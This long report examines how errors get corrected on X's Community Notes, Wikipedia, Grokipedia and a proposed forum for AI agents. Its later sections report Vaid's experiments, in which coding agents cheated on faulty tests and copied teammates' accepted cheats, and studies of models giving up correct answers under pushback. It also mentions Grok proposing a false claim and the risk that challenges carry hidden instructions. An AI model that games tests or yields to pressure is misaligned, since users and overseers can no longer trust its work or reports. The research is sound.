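In *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025) find it curious that one paper reported a reduction of about 61% while another by the same authors found no effect. They describe the second result as more recent, but its data ended 14 months before the other paper's. The findings are also compatible, because a note can sharply reduce the sharing that follows it while the programme barely changes total sharing.

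Borenstein and colleagues also cite a study in which users gained followers and engagement after a note appeared on one of their posts. The note may not have caused these gains, since a post that spreads widely can attract both a note and new followers for its author.

### Telling people who have already seen the error

X and Meta both notify some people who engaged with a post before its note appeared. Twitter began doing so in February 2023, alerting users who had replied to, liked or retweeted the post (Social Media Today, 2023). It later expanded the system to handle posts with the largest audiences.

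X notifies people who engaged with a post only after its note has been viewable for 24 hours, though it tells the post's author after six, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026). The delay presumably avoids alerting people to a note that raters soon reject. But if a note takes the median 15.3 hours to appear, the alert comes about 39 hours after the post.

In July 2026, Musk announced that X would also send a direct message to people who had interacted with a corrected post, but gave no release date. Social Media Today points out that X already notifies these users. A message may be harder to ignore than an ordinary alert, so more of them could look at the correction. It would not reach the much larger group who saw the post without interacting.

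Meta can also alert people who requested a note on the post. Its *Community Notes* page doesn't say how Meta chooses whom to alert and doesn't mention people who only liked the post.

Such alerts can reach few of a post's earlier viewers. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, noted posts averaged 2.73 million views but only about 18,000 likes, reposts and replies combined, or 0.7% of views. Even if X notified a different person for each interaction and everyone opened the alert, n would be 0.007 instead of the invented 0.5. Notifications would then raise the note's reach in the first example from 18% to about 18.6%, not 58%.

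The true share of people would be somewhat higher, because some people view a post more than once. Alerts to people who reposted the error may also inform more people than receive them, since reposters can tell their own followers. Still, someone who believed the fake dinner picture and scrolled on without liking it would receive no alert.

### When the thread is over in minutes

AI agents can finish discussing a post before a person has had time to check it. Holtz found that in Moltbook's first days, among posts that drew comments, the first comment came after a median of 24 seconds and an average of 8.0 minutes. After the heartbeat changed in February, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the median was still only 51 seconds. A note that appeared after 15.3 hours would take about 1,100 times as long as that 51-second median.

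In disputes between agents, getting more comments answered would help more than getting faster replies, because nearly all the replies that Eziz timed already came within five minutes. Doubling the share of comments that ever get a reply would raise the share answered within five minutes by more than nine percentage points, while making every reply that fast would raise it by only 0.2 points.

If Moltbook adopted notes as slow as X's, nearly all of the agents' discussion would be over before a note appeared. An agent that had already repeated the claim in another thread, or saved it in its memory files, would not learn of the correction unless something sent it back to the post.

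Nobody has measured when agents read posts, only when they comment on them. An agent that reads only the newest posts is unlikely to see an old one again, though sorting by votes can keep a post in view longer. If agents' reading were as concentrated as their replies, 98% of it would happen in the first five minutes. Without notifications, a note added the next day could then be seen in at most 2% of reads. People who found the thread through a search would still see the note.

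## Is it better to edit or withdraw an error than to answer it?

A reply or note leaves the false sentence in place and relies on readers to see the correction too. Editing or withdrawing the text removes the error, so people and agents who arrive later can't pick it up from that page. Suppose 600 of 1,000 readers see a false post before anyone corrects it, and 90% of the other 400 notice an attached note. Then 40 of those later readers miss the correction, whereas all 400 would see the right text if the post were edited. Neither a note nor an edit helps the first 600 unless the platform notifies them.

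However, the 360 people who read the note also learn that the claim is false, so they may recognise it if they see it elsewhere. People who read only the edited page don't learn that anyone made the claim.

### How a wiki replaces an error

A wiki is a website whose readers can change its pages. Each Wikipedia article has one current text, which every visitor sees, and a public history that keeps the earlier versions and records who changed what. An editor who finds a false sentence can rewrite it or restore an earlier version of the article in one step. Editors argue about the wording on a separate page, called the talk page. They can add an article to a watchlist, which shows them recent changes to it.

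When other people can edit a text, an error can be fixed without its author coming back. This avoids the main problem on Moltbook, where authors rarely return after being challenged. If the edit history is public, readers can still find the original error, though probably few look for it. But an editor can also restore an error as easily as remove one.

Wikipedia's editors get help from bots, which need approval and human supervision. One bot, ClueBot NG, uses machine learning to find and undo vandalism. It went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Geiger and Halfaker (2013) treated these outages as natural experiments and found that bad edits stayed up almost twice as long before being undone. Editors and other tools undid a smaller share of edits during the outages but caught up later. If an article has a steady stream of readers,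 doubling the delay roughly doubles the number who see the bad version.

The outages that Geiger and Halfaker studied are good evidence that a wiki can lose its fastest corrector, a program that looks for vandalism, and still recover. They are weaker evidence about plausible errors, such as a wrong date with a convincing citation, because such a program may not catch those at all.

Fast reversal can also drive people away. Halfaker et al. identify Wikipedia's quality controls, including the automated tools for rejecting contributions, as key reasons it failed to keep new editors. Over time, that could leave fewer people to catch the errors that bots miss.

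### Why Wikipedia restricts machine-written text

Undoing an edit takes seconds, but finding out whether it is wrong can take much longer. A language model can produce an article with 20 citations in less time than an editor needs to check one of them. A new article also has no earlier version to restore, so if the whole text is unreliable, editors have to rewrite or delete it.

In August 2025, the English Wikipedia began letting editors nominate suspected machine-written articles for speedy deletion, which skips the usual discussion. An article stays up during that discussion, which can take a week. Typical signs of machine writing include invented citations and phrases meant for a chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". During the debate over the rule, one reviewer complained of being "flooded non-stop with horrendous drafts".

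In March 2026, the English Wikipedia went further and banned the use of language models to write or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them to copyedit their own writing or translate articles from other language editions. The community's reason was that machine-written text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies, including the rule that readers must be able to verify what an article says. The Wiki Education Foundation, which helps students contribute to Wikipedia, had warned in January that such text often didn't match the sources it cited. Since September, Wikipedia's editing software has also displayed a warning when someone pastes in text with traces of a chatbot.

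These rules keep out accurate text along with errors. *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) argues that Wikipedia could use AI to find details and context that its articles lack. Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found no errors in Wikipedia's article about him, but thought it emphasised trivial events and left out criticism of his work.

### Grokipedia, where the author is also the editor

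Adair was comparing that article with its counterpart on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes. Elon Musk's company xAI launched it in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and it now has more than six million. Adair found 32 errors in his entry, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". A second entry credited him with the career of a baseball player with the same name.

A reader who finds an error on Grokipedia can't change the article but can highlight the passage and submit a correction through a form, according to *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026). The suggestion joins a public queue as "in review", and Grok is supposed to approve or reject it, then make the change if approved. In the first few months, the median decision took about three minutes. The system had approved 76.5% of factual corrections before it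 stopped.

In some ways, this works better than a forum. The author always receives the challenge, usually responds, and corrects the text that later readers will see. But if Grok is wrong about a fact, the same model decides whether to accept the correction. Grok's own automated accounts also made 57.8% of all edit requests in DiResta and Robertson's data. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that on 31 January 2026 Grok proposed adding to Musk's entry that the Epstein files had never mentioned him, although the batch released the day before had mentioned him several times.

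Around 24 April, Grok stopped ruling on suggested edits. It approved 12 suggestions on the ChatGPT page that day, and every later one stayed "in review". DiResta and Robertson first wondered whether Grok was avoiding sensitive subjects, so they submitted a simple update saying that SpaceX had gone public in June, but it got no decision either. They then examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decisions from the previous three months. To check whether Grok was changing articles without updating the queue, they compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found that none of the articles had changed.

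By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. Readers had been sending about 216 a week since April, which would account for only about 3,200 of them. If both figures are right, most of the backlog had built up before the system stopped, and the three-minute median left out many suggestions that never got a decision.

The public log of corrections was unreliable too. Grokipedia attaches each suggestion to the passage the reader highlighted. A mass rewrite on 14 March seems to have removed or changed many of those passages, and the log then relabelled accepted suggestions as "rejected" because they could no longer be matched to them. Of ten accepted edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales, nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include them. A reader relying on the log would conclude that Grok had rejected corrections it had made.

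On 30 September, DiResta told Indicator that Grokipedia was accepting edits again. Alexios Mantzarlis of Indicator then checked its pages on ten countries whose leadership had changed since April and found that eight named the wrong head of government. The page on the United Kingdom still listed Keir Starmer, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Wikipedia had recorded the change the day it happened. Grokipedia's SpaceX page mentioned the June share sale in its third paragraph but described it further down as still to come. Editing one sentence can leave the same error elsewhere on the page, so the article contradicts itself.

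The ten country pages show how outdated Grokipedia was, but they aren't a fair sample of its accuracy, because Mantzarlis chose pages that had needed an update during the freeze. The freeze itself is the more serious problem, because nobody outside the company could take over making corrections. When ClueBot NG failed on Wikipedia, other editors and tools kept correcting errors.

### Three manuscripts withdrawn in a day

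Withdrawal suits a text whose main claim is wrong, because editing a sentence or two can't fix it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, reporting solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse) had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

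OpenAI announced the withdrawals in the change log of the GitHub repository where it had posted the manuscripts. It also put a notice on each withdrawn paper explaining the gap in the proof, so someone who follows an old link can find out what was wrong without knowing about the log. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs and clarifying what some results depended on. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors.

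Finding errors by reading is slow. Melissa Lee of Monash University, quoted by the Mastodon account theHigherGeometer (2026), describes a senior colleague who tried to read one of the papers. He found it so unintelligible that, at a journal, "it would have gone straight into the bin".

About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A sign error that breaks a proof will also stop the code from compiling, so nobody has to follow the whole argument to find it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, explains that people still have to confirm that the theorem in the code is the one in the paper, and that the code compiles.

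Buzzard gives an example of how the first check can fail. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone could state this theorem in Lean for all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero. The statement would then be false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as a well-formed statement, but no proof of it would compile. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because a proof of that statement can compile without proving what the paper says.

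Of the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's papers, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered more.

Compiling can also require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. Most proofs are far smaller. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model check their own papers this way.

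None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is consistent with Lean's ability to catch errors in proofs, but it is weak evidence, because all three failed through a single error and more than half of all the papers had no code. The better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean accepts a proof only if every step passes its check.

As more proofs go through Lean, errors are more likely to be in the definitions than in the arguments. The company Axiom recently proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its theorem means. Xena reports that Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have carefully checked all the relevant definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean, but warn that doing it badly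 would probably cause lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library could affect every theorem that uses it, much as one sign error brought down three manuscripts.

### What deletion removes

OpenAI could have deleted the three papers without comment. A year earlier, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil did something closer to that after posting on X that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks these problems, called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Sherwood News. Weil acknowledged the mistake and deleted the post.

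The deletion left Bloom's objection without the post it disputed. People can still read Weil's words because news articles, such as Olson's (2025) *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, quoted them. An AI agent's error on a little-read forum is unlikely to get such coverage. If the agent deletes the post, the evidence of the error may disappear too, and other agents can repeat the claim without anyone knowing that it has already been shown to be wrong.

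A visible withdrawal keeps that evidence. Journals mark a retracted paper and explain why they retracted it. When they aren't yet sure whether to retract, they can take the milder step of issuing an expression of concern, as *Science* did for a 2024 study in which conversations with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. The researchers had found inconsistencies in their data but said their conclusions still held after a new analysis. The paper stayed available with a warning while the question was open, whereas deleting it could have removed a correct result.

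Who can withdraw an error matters as much as the form the correction takes. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* concerns a paper on arXiv, a website for research that hasn't yet been peer reviewed. MIT had no confidence in the paper's data and told the author to request its withdrawal. The author didn't, and MIT understood that only authors could request this, so it had to ask arXiv to act. A forum that lets only the author edit or delete a post has the same weakness, which is worse when the author is an agent that never returns or whose owner has switched it off.

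### Copies and machine readers

Editing or withdrawing an error doesn't correct the citations and copies other people have already made. Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning* describes a paper from May 2025 that researchers had cited hundreds of times before its retraction. Those citations remain in the later papers unless their authors or publishers correct them too. Similarly, editing a social media post doesn't change screenshots of the old version.

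AI systems can also spread an error from one site to another. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 count of about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia by AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million for Wikipedia. After Grokipedia stopped updating in April, AI systems could continue to use its outdated entries in answers on other sites, where a reader might not see the source page.

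A notice on the original helps only if the AI reading it recognises the notice. Retraction Watch (2025) listed a study that found AI unreliable at identifying retracted papers. Newer models may do better, but even a model that recognises every notice will miss one added after it read the page.

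## How should a space for AI agents be built so that errors get corrected?

Wikis, X and Moltbook each have some features that could help correct an agent's error. The table shows whether researchers have tested seven such features on agents, only on people, or not at all.

| Feature | Step it repairs | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the text of a challenge into the author's next session | Response | Tested on agents | Exposes the agent to text from strangers |
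| Make answering a required step | Response | Tested on agents, inconclusive | Empty replies and hasty concessions |
| Show an open challenge on the post | Readers see the dispute | Untested | Casts doubt on true posts |
| Allow notes on replies | Adding the correction | Tested on people only, mostly on posts | Raters' time |
| Return corrections through the programming interface | Readers see the correction | Tested on agents, in coding tasks | More text in every request |
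| Notify everyone who received the error | Earlier readers see the correction | Untested | More messages to read |
| Correct the text and keep a public edit history | Adding the correction | Tested on people only | Keeps the error within reach |

Showing agents the challenges to their posts is the best-supported measure. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, all four models used more repair phrases when they could see the challenge. The platform should also send the disputed sentence, because an agent may not remember its post. A hostile challenger could hide instructions in the challenge. The platform could reduce that risk, though not remove it, by marking the text as material to assess rather than commands to follow.

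Challenges should also be specific. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that language models often obscure their disagreement with agreeable or indirect phrasing. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) argues that giving an agent the right answer doesn't show it which step of its reasoning to revise. A form could have separate fields for the disputed sentence, the faulty step, a proposed correction and a source.

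The agent's checklist should include answering challenges, although Moltbook tried this in March and the results were too unclear to show whether it works. General advice may do little. When Lee told Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason, the instruction made no measurable difference. An agent should be able to answer "I couldn't check this" and leave the challenge open, so that it doesn't have to concede or bluff.

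A label on the web page helps people, but agents read through the API, so the platform has to return the correction there as well. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested something similar with coding agents that could read a teammate's cheat, which an automatic check had accepted because it passed a faulty test. A note above the code acknowledging that the test was faulty roughly halved cheating in two of the models. Without the note, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents and 61% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated, compared with 44% and 32% when the note was there. It helped less with GPT-5.6 Luna, where 81% still cheated, down from 95%.

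Notes on replies would let people correct an assistant like Grok where it made the mistake. X already allows these notes but rarely shows them, so allowing them isn't enough. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 20% of contributors have written a note that reached consensus. A platform could save raters' time by sending them only replies that many people have seen or that the author hasn't defended.

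An agent forum could notify more of the accounts that read an error about its correction than X does. Agents request posts from the server, so it can record which accounts received the error, including those that never voted or replied.

### A wrong command, from post to correction

Suppose a forum has all seven features. At 10:00, agent A posts the backup command from the earlier example and says it leaves older copies alone. At 10:02, agent C fills in a challenge form, quoting that sentence and linking to the manual page that contradicts it. The forum displays the challenge on the post and includes it whenever an agent requests the post.

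A's next session begins at 10:30. The forum sends A the sentence A wrote, C's objection and the link. A follows the checklist and checks the evidence before answering. It reads the manual and runs the command in a test folder containing two old copies, and the command deletes both. At 10:33, A replaces the command with a safe one and adds a dated line about the mistake, while the edit history keeps the original.

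The forum then notifies every account that received the old version. Suppose 300 agents received the post before the challenge, 400 while the challenge was open, and 300 after the edit. The false sentence reached the first 700 agents, and the last 300 received only the safe command. If half of those 700 start another session and read the notice, correction reach is 50%.

Agent E's comment still recommends the original command, so it needs its own note. If A hasn't answered after three sessions, the forum sends the challenge to raters, who can attach a note to the post without A's involvement. None of this restores the backups of anyone who ran the command before 10:33, so the notice should also explain how to recover them, if possible.

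### When the challenge is wrong

A could run the command to find out who was right. Many claims can't be tested this way, and an agent may then give up a correct answer because someone objected.

Current models differ widely in how they handle objections. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed about 760,000 exchanges with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model had given an answer, and most replays added a line of pushback from a user. They compared each of these replays with one that omitted the line, to isolate its effect. Six of the models also answered arithmetic questions with known answers.

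Claude Sonnet 4.6 mostly responded to pushback by recalculating. After a mildly worded doubt, it abandoned wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. Under four of the six polite forms of pushback, 70% to 91% of its replies showed new calculations, and 85% to 94% of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to give in. When the user asserted the opposite answer fairly confidently, Haiku switched in 98% of the replies that showed no calculation, and it abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

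A model that resists one kind of pushback may yield to another. On moral questions, an opposing opinion made GPT-5-mini switch 38 points more often, but a mild doubt added only 5. Haiku switched 13 points more often after an opposing opinion and 22 points more often after a mild doubt. A platform that screens agents with only one kind of challenge could therefore miss those that are easily swayed by another.

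Saving an agent's working might help it defend a correct answer. Pushback made Sonnet abandon its earlier answer 17 to 32 points more often when that answer gave just the result, but only 4 to 6 points more often when it included a full, correct calculation. However, a calculation with a mistake also protected the wrong answer, and the benefit for right answers was uncertain on new questions.

Language models are more likely to give up a correct answer when several peers dispute it than when one does. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) told 23 open-weight models that other models disagreed with their correct answers. On short factual questions, the models changed 42.5% of these answers when one peer disagreed and 71.0% when four did. On a broad multiple-choice test, they changed 11.2% and 22.8%. A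 forum should therefore show an agent the evidence for a challenge to its post, but not how many other agents support the challenge.

Telling agents to stand firm makes them reject more valid corrections. The strongest published method that Hussain and Nielbo tested helped models keep 7.9 points more of their right answers on the multiple-choice test, but made them accept 15.3 points fewer corrections from peers who were right. Reasoning step by step improved both figures, by 7.2 and 9.6 points, but only in subjects where the models could reliably work out the answer. On factual recall, models that reasoned first still improved on one measure only by getting worse on the other. Those models worked from memory, so an agent that can open a source might do better.

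An argument alone isn't a safe substitute for a source. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, 487 answers changed only after the agents read their peers' reasoning. About 30% went from wrong to right, 34% from right to wrong, and 36% from one wrong answer to another.

Very small models may be unsuited to open challenges. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026), challenges to two models with between 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters turned about 42% of right answers into wrong ones and corrected only about 13% of wrong ones. At those rates, challenges raise accuracy only if fewer than a quarter of the challenged answers are right.

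### Floods and false alarms

Hostile accounts could exploit a duty to answer by flooding an agent with challenges. If Moltbook still limits agents to 100 comments a day, answering 100 challenges would use up an agent's daily allowance. The forum could group objections to the same sentence so that one answer covers them all, and limit how many challenges an account can file. There should also be a limit across all of an owner's accounts, because Wiz's figures imply that the average Moltbook owner had about 88 agents.

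Repeating a challenge can also make an agent abandon a correct answer. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine. A request to reconsider changed 4% to 11% of their answers. Contradicting them turned right answers into wrong ones in 13% to 27.5% of trials. The exact sizes are doubtful, since the changed answers imply an average accuracy loss of about 13 points, but Jittham reports 6.3. Still, once an agent has answered a challenge, the forum should reopen it only if someone brings new evidence.

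Labels on open challenges could also discredit true posts. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 posts are false, and agents challenge 60% of the false ones and 5% of the true ones. Then 30 false posts and about 48 true ones would be labeled. The label should therefore state that an agent disputes a particular sentence, link to the evidence and include the author's answer. The label shouldn't be removed on votes alone, because coordinated groups may suppress valid corrections, as Augenstein and colleagues warn about Community Notes.

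### Raters with the same blind spots

If the author doesn't answer, the forum needs raters, and AI agents are the cheapest available. But ten agents may agree because they share a mistake. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same provider, and that more accurate judges weren't necessarily more independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of judging model.

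A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If the errors of *m* raters are equally large and every pair has correlation *ρ*, averaging the raters is worth

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent raters. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, and cites values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At 0.77, ten raters are worth 1.3 independent ones. At 0.2, they are worth 3.6.

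The 0.77 correlation probably overstates how many false beliefs the models share. A forecasting error is the difference between the forecast and what happened, so two models that gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief. The figures for people come from other research, which may have used easier or harder questions.

Bridging wouldn't catch errors that models share, because it looks for agreement among raters who usually disagree, and models with the same blind spot agree on the error. Asking each rater about a claim and its opposite can catch some mistakes, since a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this check misses a shared error that the models hold consistently, because their answers don't contradict each other.

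Discussion among raters can introduce errors. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents running the model Ministral abandoned 70% of their correct answers to a set of hard arithmetic problems after seeing their peers' reasoning. Raters should therefore submit their verdicts before they see anyone else's.

Raters that share a model can still be useful when they have a clear rule to apply. In one of Vaid's experiments, the reviewer ran on the same model as the coding agents and approved only one of 172 cheats. For claims that no rule or test can settle, some of the forum's raters should be people, and people should also check a random sample of the agents' verdicts.

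### Agents may copy an answer that others have rejected

Agents may still repeat an error after a correction is attached to it. Vaid studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions prohibited tailoring code to the tests and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Writing code that passed the faulty test counted as cheating.

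Of the GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Most Luna agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected". Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In the experiment with the AI reviewer, 34% of agents cheated after seeing the cheat, which was nearly always labelled "rejected". It isn't clear how much of that 34% came from seeing the cheat, because between 0% and 44% of Luna agents cheated without seeing one, depending on the setup.

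Warnings in a team chat reduced cheating more, as long as nobody had accepted the cheat yet. When the cheat had no label, a message from an honest agent naming the faulty test and the rule reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In another experiment, two warnings reduced it from 61 of 80 to 2. But when the cheat was labeled "accepted", 82% of agents still cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when it had no label.

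The same pattern appeared in 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Three rounds after the first infections appeared, 30% of agents were cheating when there were no warnings, compared with 12% when there were.

Vaid's percentages probably overstate how often agents would repeat a false claim after seeing its correction. The coding agents knew the cheat broke a rule and could see that it would pass a test that honest work failed, whereas an agent that repeats a wrong date usually doesn't know it is wrong and gains nothing comparable. Copying a faulty command is more like copying the cheat, because the command may appear to work, which gives an agent looking for a working solution a reason to copy it.

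On a forum, upvotes could act like Vaid's "accepted" label, so the forum could hide a post's score while a challenge is open. After a correction, it could return the new text by default and the old version only on request. No one has tested either precaution, and Vaid leaves open whether removing a rejected cheat from the record would stop it from spreading.

### What a platform should publish

For each community, the platform should publish how often authors return to answer, how often correction loops close, what share of those who received an error later received its correction, and how long corrections took. Outsiders can measure the first two from public threads, but only the platform knows who received an error and who later received its correction. Separate figures are needed because one average could hide a community where authors rarely answer. Zhang and colleagues found that author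 return ranged from 32% to 51% even among the five Reddit communities they studied. The platform should also give the number of cases behind each percentage.

If the median time to answer a challenge covers only answered challenges, it can be a few seconds on a forum where almost nobody answers. Reporting the share of all challenges answered within an hour, a day and a week would avoid this, because unanswered ones would stay in the total. The platform could report the time from post to challenge separately, to show whether errors go unnoticed or challenges go unanswered.

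A forum can have a high closed-loop rate even when authors abandon many true claims. Suppose agents challenge 100 claims, of which 30 are false and 70 are true, and authors concede on 24 of the false claims and 14 of the true ones. The forum reports 38 concessions, but it gains at most 10 correct claims, because even if authors replace all 24 false claims with correct ones, they also give up 14 true ones. The platform should therefore have people check a random sample of challenges and publish how many false claims authors corrected and how many true ones they abandoned.

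### The missing experiment

Comparing Moltbook with Reddit can't separate the effects of the agents and the forum. Zhang and colleagues point out that separating them would require running the same models under Reddit-like threading. Researchers could create many copies of one forum, fill them with agents that have the same models, memory and schedules, and randomly make each copy flat or threaded. Agents could reply only to the post in flat copies but to any comment in threaded ones, where the interface would return each comment with its replies.

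Half the copies of each type could also put the text of challenges into the author's next session. This would show whether threading helps by itself or only when agents receive the challenge. Researchers should plant both true and false claims and have scripted accounts challenge some of each, so they can count how often agents retract true claims as well as how often they correct false ones.

Researchers would need to randomise whole forums, because agents in the same forum influence one another. Suppose 1.2% of authors return in the flat version, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5% at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 325 challenges per version if the outcomes were independent. If each copy of the forum has 50 challenges, and outcomes in the same copy have a correlation of 0.05, they would need 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45, times as many. That is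 about 1,120 challenges per version, which would take 23 copies.

Moltbook could run an easier test of the required step on its live forum. Agents fetch their checklist from Moltbook's server, so Moltbook could randomly assign half of them a version that requires them to answer challenges, then compare how often the two groups return. Some agents use their own checklists or an old saved copy, so the comparison should include every agent assigned to each version, including those that never fetched it.
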